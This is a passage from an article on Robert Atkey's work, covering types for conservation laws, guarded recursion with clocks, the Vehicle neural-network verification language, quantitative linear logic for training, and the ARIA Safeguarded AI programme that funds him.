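Likewise, invariance under shifts in time gives conservation of energy, and invariance under rotation gives conservation of angular momentum. A pendulum's type shows that adding a full turn to its angle changes nothing, but this yields no conserved quantity because Noether's theorem applies only to continuous symmetries. A damped spring loses energy, but its type shows a symmetry that combines a shift in time with a change of scale, which gives a less familiar conserved quantity.

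Atkey acknowledges that the physics in these examples is standard. The new part is that a type is enough to establish the symmetry. However, a Lagrangian can have the symmetry without having the type. Multiplying out (x₁ − x₂)² into x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² leaves the Lagrangian just as symmetric, but the rules no longer give it the same type, because they allow multiplication only for numbers that translation leaves unchanged. Atkey also worked out the types by hand and treated division and square roots as if they were always defined. He hoped for a system that would take a Lagrangian and output its conservation laws, and suggested field theories as a further application.

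### Productive programs

The paper with McBride is about programs that should run forever, such as servers. A program that generates a stream, such as an endless list of integers, is productive if it produces every finite part of the stream in finite time. Agda and Rocq, where programs also serve as proofs, have to reject unproductive programs because a program that never returns a result could "prove" anything.

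These systems traditionally relied on a syntactic check. Write `cons x s` for the stream that starts with x and continues with s. The check requires every recursive call to be inside a `cons`, so it accepts the endless stream of ones:

```
ones = cons 1 ones
```

The check correctly rejects a function that filters a stream, because the program searches forever if no element passes the filter. But Danielsson (2010) points out in *Beating the Productivity Checker Using Embedded Languages* that many productive programs also fail the check.

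Atkey and McBride (2013), in *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion*, illustrate this with a function that merges two streams:

```
mergef f (cons x xs) (cons y ys) = f x y (mergef f xs ys)
```

The function f receives the first element of each stream and the merged remainder. If `f x y s = cons (x + y) s`, `mergef` adds the streams element by element and is productive. If `f x y s = s`, it discards every pair of elements and never outputs anything. The definition of `mergef` contains no `cons` around the recursive call, so a syntactic check rejects it whatever f is. One can make f return instructions that `mergef` then carries out, but no single format for the instructions covers every f that makes `mergef` productive.

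Hiroshi Nakano had proposed a type that makes the distinction. ▷A, pronounced "later A", is the type of values of type A that become available one time step later, or "tomorrow". Building a stream takes an element today and the rest tomorrow, and f has to accept its third argument on the same terms:

```
cons : Integer → ▷Stream → Stream
f    : Integer → Integer → ▷Stream → Stream
```

The good f passes s to `cons`, which accepts a ▷Stream. The bad f would immediately return a stream that is available only at the next time step, so it does not have the required type.

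Recursive definitions use an operation called a fixpoint:

```
fix : (▷A → A) → A
```

Its argument is a function that produces an A now from the same A one time step later. For `ones`, this function takes s to `cons 1 s`. The ordinary type, (A → A) → A, would also accept the function that returns its input unchanged, in which case the recursion would loop forever without defining anything.

In the new version of `mergef`, the recursive function and the remainders of both streams are available tomorrow. Another operation, of type ▷(A → B) → ▷A → ▷B, applies the function to the remainders tomorrow and produces the ▷Stream that f needs. The type checker can then accept `mergef` once and check each f separately.

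### Clocks

Nakano's types cause trouble when a program takes a finite piece of an infinite stream. The function `take` should return the first n elements as an ordinary list:

```
take 0       s = []
take (n + 1) s = x : take n s′    where (x, s′) = split s
```

Here `split` separates a stream into its first element x and the remainder s′, which has type ▷Stream. The recursive call needs a Stream, so the definition fails to type-check. The whole list must be available now, but the stream's second element is available only one time step later, and the third two steps later. This delay is useful while a program is building a stream, but is an obstacle once the stream is complete.

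Atkey and McBride solved this by attaching a clock variable κ to each "later". `Stream κ` is the type of a stream under construction on clock κ, and the stream's remainder has type `▷κ (Stream κ)`. A finished stream has type `∀κ. Stream κ`, which means it works on every clock. One can think of a clock as a counter that runs down to zero. A finished stream works however high the counter starts, so one can read any finite number of elements by starting the counter high enough.

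A new operation removes a "later" when it applies to every clock:

```
force : (∀κ. ▷κ A) → (∀κ. A)
```

The quantifier is essential. An operation of type ▷A → A would let `fix` produce an element of every type, including types that represent false propositions. With `force`, a program can split a finished stream into an integer and another finished stream:

```
split : (∀κ. Stream κ) → Integer × (∀κ. Stream κ)
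```

The integer does not depend on a clock. The remainder s′ now has the type that `take` requires, so the definition above type-checks unchanged.

Clocks also distinguish functions that give identical results on finished streams. Both `map` and `maap` apply a function to every element, but `map` handles one element at a time and `maap` waits for two:

```
map  : ∀κ. (Integer → Integer) → Stream κ → Stream κ
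maap : (Integer → Integer) → (∀κ. Stream κ) → (∀κ. Stream κ)
```

The difference matters when a stream refers to itself:

```
nats    = cons 0 (map  (+1) nats)
badnats = cons 0 (maap (+1) badnats)
```

The first definition produces 0, 1, 2 and so on, because `map` needs only the 0 to produce the 1. In the second, `maap` needs the first two elements of `badnats` before it can produce anything, but the second element is `maap`'s own first output. The types rule out the second definition because `map` accepts a stream that is still under construction on the same clock, while `maap` requires a finished one, which `badnats` cannot supply from inside its own definition.

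The same method applies to some programs without infinite data. Richard Bird's `replaceMin` replaces every number in a tree with the smallest one in a single pass. It feeds the minimum into the traversal that computes it, which looks circular, but works because the program uses the minimum only to build the new tree. In Atkey and McBride's version, the types mark both the minimum and the new tree as available "later", and guarantee that the program finishes.

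To prove that their rules work, Atkey and McBride again used relations, interpreting each type as a relation that depends on how much time remains on each clock. When no steps remain, ▷κ A relates all values, because there is no later step in which a program could use them. With n + 1 steps left, it relates whatever A relates with n steps left. Induction on the number of steps then shows that `fix` is safe. The main theorem is that every complete program yields a proper value, so a program whose type is a finished stream never gets stuck. The clocks have no effect at run time.

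### Later systems

The 2013 language had no dependent types, so a programmer could write a productive stream but could not state and prove theorems about it in the same language. It also allowed only simple forms of recursion on finite data. Atkey and McBride wanted a clock that measured time into the past, which might justify more flexible recursion, but had not found a semantics for it. They also prohibited applying a quantified program to a clock that already appeared in its type, to keep separate time streams from merging.

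Clouston, Bizjak and colleagues (2015), in *Programming and Reasoning with Guarded Recursion for Coinductive Types*, developed the guarded lambda-calculus, a simply typed language with its own operational semantics. They used a type constructor inspired by modal logic and clock quantification to turn a stream under construction into a finished one. This constructor allows functions that look ahead in their input, such as one that returns every second element of a stream. That function cannot be typed with Nakano's types alone, because its nth output depends on an input nearly twice as far along.

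Rasmus Møgelberg and others extended clock quantification to dependent types, one of the goals Atkey and McBride had set. Clocked cubical type theory, introduced in 2022, combines clocks with cubical type theory, in which a proof that two things are equal behaves like a path between them. In the combined theory, one can prove that two streams are equal if they agree at every position. In the standard type theories behind Agda and Rocq, this generally requires an additional axiom.

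## From type theory to neural network verification

### AISEC and the ARIA project

In 2020, the year of Atkey's first paper on neural networks, the Scottish universities of Heriot-Watt, Edinburgh and Strathclyde began a joint project on the same subject. AISEC (AI Secure and Explainable by Construction) aimed to express safety and security rules for AI systems as types, so that automatic tools could check them. Its test areas were autonomous vehicles and chatbots. Komendantskaya's laboratory at Heriot-Watt led the work, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder, paid for it.

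The AISEC team page lists six investigators. Atkey was the only one from Strathclyde, and Aspinall, his former supervisor, was one of two from Edinburgh. Daggitt and Kokke worked on the project as researchers. The partners included Edwin Brady, who created Idris 2, and Guy Katz, one of the developers of the neural network verifier Marabou. The project has finished. The University of Edinburgh's *AISEC* page gives the end date as December 2024, but another page from the university gives August 2023.

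Atkey kept publishing on type theory in these years. The AISEC publication list includes a 2021 paper he wrote with McBride and others on the syntax of programming languages.

A second grant followed in September 2024, for a project called Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML. It is one of 22 theory projects in *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The University of Strathclyde lists Atkey as principal investigator and Radu Mardare as co-investigator, while ARIA names Komendantskaya and Atkey as the project's leaders. Strathclyde gives the end date as 31 August 2026, and ARIA still listed the project as active that month.

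Atkey's personal statement on the Strathclyde page does not mention AI. The grants and papers show the order of events but not why he took up the subject.

### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Reading the weights reveals little about what the network will do with a new input. Verifiers such as Marabou can still prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some region, or find an input for which it does not. But the network is usually one component of a larger program, and people care about whether the whole program is safe.

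Vehicle is a language for connecting the two kinds of proof. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle* (2025), a paper with Atkey as third author, split the problem into three lemmas. Write f for the network and s for the rest of the program. A function e converts real quantities, such as metres, into the unitless numbers the network accepts, and u converts its outputs back. The aim is to prove a property Ψ of the whole system. Φ is what the system needs from its neural component, stated in real quantities, and Ξ is a matching property of the bare network:

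```
(1) for every function h:  if Φ(h), then Ψ(s(h))
(2) for every network g:   if Ξ(g), then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
(3) Ξ(f)
```

Lemma 3 and lemma 2 together give Φ(u ∘ f ∘ e), and lemma 1 then gives Ψ for the finished program.

Interactive theorem provers are good at lemma 1, which concerns ordinary code. They are poor at lemma 3. The largest network verified entirely inside one has a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers can handle millions. Neither kind of tool suits lemma 2. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code, and theorem provers would require someone to write out Ξ by hand, possibly with tens of thousands of inputs that have no readable meaning. Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. Without a tool to bridge it, engineers write the specification separately for training, verification and theorem proving, and have to trust that the three versions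 agree.

### A car in a crosswind

Their example is a car that must stay on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The controller, a small neural network, receives the current reading x and the previous reading x′, and outputs c, the change in sideways velocity.

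If neither the wind nor the velocity changed, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last one. Its next position would be twice the current position minus the previous one. The controller's output and the change in the wind add to this:

```
next position = 2 · current − previous + c + change in wind
```

The controller has only the readings. Using 2x − x′ in place of the true positions introduces an error of at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. If the controller keeps c + 2x − x′ within 1.25 of zero, the car will be less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road. The next reading will then be within 3.25, and the argument repeats. This gives the requirement Φ:

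```
if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |x′| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − x′| < 1.25
```

Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road, which is lemma 1.

The function e rescales readings in metres from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so the network's first input is x0 = (x + 4)/8, and x = 8·x0 − 4. The previous reading, x′, becomes x1 in the same way. The limits ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and 2x − x′ becomes 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4. If y0 stands for the network's output c, then 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 must lie between 2.75 and 5.25.

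A verifier looks for violations, so Vehicle generates one query for each way of breaking the rule. The query for the lower limit is:

```
0.09375 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.90625
0.09375 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.90625
16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75
```

If Marabou finds no solution to either query, the network satisfies Φ. Suppose instead the controller always outputs 0. Then x0 = x1 = 0.25 solves the query above, since 4 − 2 + 0 = 2. Vehicle converts this solution back into real units and reports that the controller fails when both readings are −2 metres.

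The conversion is easy for two readings but harder for images. Verifiers generally accept queries only about a network's inputs and outputs, so the compiler must solve for and eliminate every other variable. The standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. In *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024), Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey avoid most of this work by treating a whole image as one variable wherever possible. Their compiler turned the ten standard properties of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, into 42 queries in about half a second. For two other common kinds of specification, compilation time grew linearly with the number of inputs.

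### Three targets and one type checker

From one specification, Vehicle produces queries for Marabou, a loss function for training in TensorFlow, and code for Agda. A real network is too large to represent in Agda, so Agda accepts Vehicle's result without checking it. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file with each result. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails.

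Vehicle's dependent types record the dimensions of each array, so the type checker catches a specification that reads past the end of an image. Less usually, the compiler also uses the checker to explain why Marabou cannot handle a specification. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, in which a variable may be multiplied by a constant but not by another variable. It also cannot handle alternating quantifiers, as in "for every x there is a y". Some Vehicle specifications are more than 300 lines long, so a bare message that one is non-linear would not help much.

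To produce a better error message, the compiler removes all the types and runs the same checker again under different rules. These rules track, for example, whether each expression is linear, meaning that it can multiply a variable by a constant such as three but not by another variable. The checker builds a proof as it runs, so when it rejects a specification, the compiler can use the derivation to explain to the user where the problem arose. Another run with different rules determines which conditions Agda must be able to compute.

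Atkey contributed more to the design than to the code. According to the paper's contribution statement, Daggitt, Kokke, Atkey and Komendantskaya developed the concept and did the analysis, with help from Luca Arnaboldi. Daggitt and Kokke wrote the implementation, with help from Atkey and Natalia Slusarz. Atkey, Daggitt and Kokke also published Agda proofs that the translations to loss functions and verifier queries are sound, but there is no such proof for the translation to Agda.

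Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the car is a toy example, but they believe theirs is the first modular proof of this kind to combine both sorts of prover. Vehicle cannot verify anything that Marabou cannot. The newer compiler still rejects alternating quantifiers, and although it accepts some non-linear constraints, few verifiers do. Vehicle also treats a network's numbers as exact, while real networks round them, sometimes to as few as 4 bits. Finally, it needs a precise specification, and no one can write down exactly which images show a cat, so the method is hard to apply to most of computer vision and language processing.

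### Quantitative linear logic

A network trained only on examples often fails verification, so Vehicle also compiles specifications for use in training. Training reduces a loss, a number measuring how badly the network performs. A differentiable logic translates a specification into an additional loss, so training also pushes the network towards satisfying the specification. This doesn't guarantee that the finished network will satisfy it, and how to obtain such a guarantee is an open problem.

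It is also unclear what the loss means. In DL2, a well-known differentiable logic from 2019, the loss is 0 exactly when the network satisfies the specification. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026), Capucci, Atkey and colleagues object that this result is of little use, because in practice the loss never reaches exactly 0. If one network has a loss of 0.001 and another has a loss of 1,000, DL2's theorem implies that both violate the specification, but not that the first is closer to satisfying it.

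Translating "and" and "or" is also difficult. If a network must satisfy two conditions, training can use the larger of their losses, but it then gets no signal about the other condition, even when the losses are as close as 5 and 4.9. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation on real numbers can always respond to both inputs, give the same result however three or more inputs are grouped, and return their shared value when both inputs are equal. They gave up the second property, while Capucci and colleagues gave up the third.

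Their logic, pQLL, has truth values from 0 (false) to infinity (true). It interprets "or" as the p-sum and "and" as a matching harmonic sum:

```
a or b  = (a^p + b^p)^(1/p)
a and b = (a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p)
```

For a = 3 and b = 4, the p-sum is 7 when p = 1, 5 when p = 2, and about 4.02 when p = 10. In general, if b is the larger number, the p-sum lies between b and 2^(1/p) · b. Since 2^(1/p) approaches 1 as p grows, the p-sum approaches max(a, b). The harmonic sum approaches min(a, b) as p grows. Training with a small p uses a smooth function that responds to both inputs, and increasing p brings that function closer to ordinary logic.

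The drawback is that "a or a" has a higher value than a, so repeating a statement changes its value. Linear logic already accounts for repetition, and pQLL is a numerical version of part of it. Multiplication is a second kind of "and". It distributes over p-sums, so a · (b or c) equals (a · b) or (a · c), which helps ensure that one can remove detours from proofs.

Fuzzy logics also give statements degrees of truth, but a proof in them is usually either valid or not. In pQLL the proofs have values too. Take the proof that A follows from "A or A". It considers two cases, and in each case A follows from A, which is an axiom of value 1. The rule for reasoning by cases combines the two values with the harmonic sum, so for p = 1 the proof has value:

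```
1 / (1/1 + 1/1) = 1/2
```

For other values of p it is 2^(−1/p), which approaches 1, the value one would expect in ordinary logic, as p grows.

The main result for machine learning, the adequacy theorem, connects these values to the loss. Fix one input and treat the network's outputs for it as axioms with numerical values. For any specification φ, the theorem then states:

```
e^(−loss of φ) = degree to which the network satisfies φ
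               = provability of φ from those axioms
```

The provability of φ is the highest value that its proofs reach or approach. Every loss now corresponds to a degree of satisfaction, so reducing the loss from 2 to 1 raises that degree from about 0.14 to 0.37.

The theorem covers only propositional specifications, which cannot quantify over infinitely many inputs. A typical robustness property requires the network to give the same answer for every small change to an image, and there are infinitely many such changes. Training approximates this requirement by searching for the worst change, but the search can miss it. Capucci and colleagues plan to add quantifiers that average over inputs, following Capucci's *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (2024).

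The theorem also does not replace a verifier. Capucci and colleagues derive a yes-or-no version in which a network satisfies a specification if the degree of satisfaction is above 0. This standard is very lenient, because e^(−loss) is above 0 for every finite loss, however large.

### Experiments

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested whether QLL helps in practice. Atkey was not an author. They trained small image classifiers with QLL, DL2, four fuzzy logics and STL, the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas, and compared them with networks trained on data alone. They then used Marabou, through Vehicle, to check whether each network satisfied its specification for every image within a distance ε of a test image.

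The table gives the percentage of test cases that Marabou verified, averaged over five training runs.

| Property | Data only | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing never scores below footwear, or the reverse (ε = 0.1) | 19.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite faces of a die is visible (ε = 4/255) | 6.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| The correct digit scores above a threshold (ε = 0.1) | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
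| The correct digit scores highest (ε = 0.2) | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 46.0 |

QLL did best or tied for best on all four, and reduced ordinary accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.2 percentage points. The tie with STL is expected because the threshold property contains no "and" or "or", which the two logics interpret differently. The paper's introduction gives 97.4% for clothing and footwear, but its results give 87.2%.

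The results for the fuzzy logics show why verification matters. On the last property, a standard attack failed to find a counterexample in 92% to 95% of attempts on networks trained with these logics, yet Marabou verified none of the cases it checked. For networks trained with QLL, the attack failed in 68% of attempts and Marabou verified 46% of cases, with another 30% undecided when it reached its 30-second limit.

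Results varied a lot between runs. The 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and QLL's lead over STL on the dice is well within the variation. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations that do not reflect real applications. They could not separate the effect of QLL's "and" and "or" from the effect of its range of values, and they have not proved that a low enough loss ensures successful verification.

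### Atkey's public position on AI

Atkey's clearest public position on AI is in the pQLL paper, written with four co-authors. Its main thesis is that verifying machine learning needs a new, quantitative foundation in logic. Two networks can behave almost identically while one barely satisfies a specification and the other barely violates it, and Atkey and his co-authors consider it unreasonable to give them opposite verdicts. They also want the logic to use operations that already have a meaning in statistics and machine learning.

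The Vehicle paper makes the more practical case that experts who know nothing about machine learning should be able to read and check specifications. It also describes the general challenge of designing systems so that engineers can prove the safety-critical properties, such as staying on the road, while the neural components remain free to pursue other goals.

Neither paper gives Atkey's views on wider AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI.

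The programme that funded him does take a position on these questions. In its original thesis, from early 2024, it hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" with mathematical safety guarantees. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), programme director Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely now. She argues that AI agents produce software much faster than people can verify it, and that AI-assisted proof could close the gap and make society more resilient. Because AI progressed faster than expected, the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general verification tools, and it now focuses first on cybersecurity. These are Ammann's views and decisions. ARIA did not change the contracts or objectives of existing tooling projects, including Atkey's.
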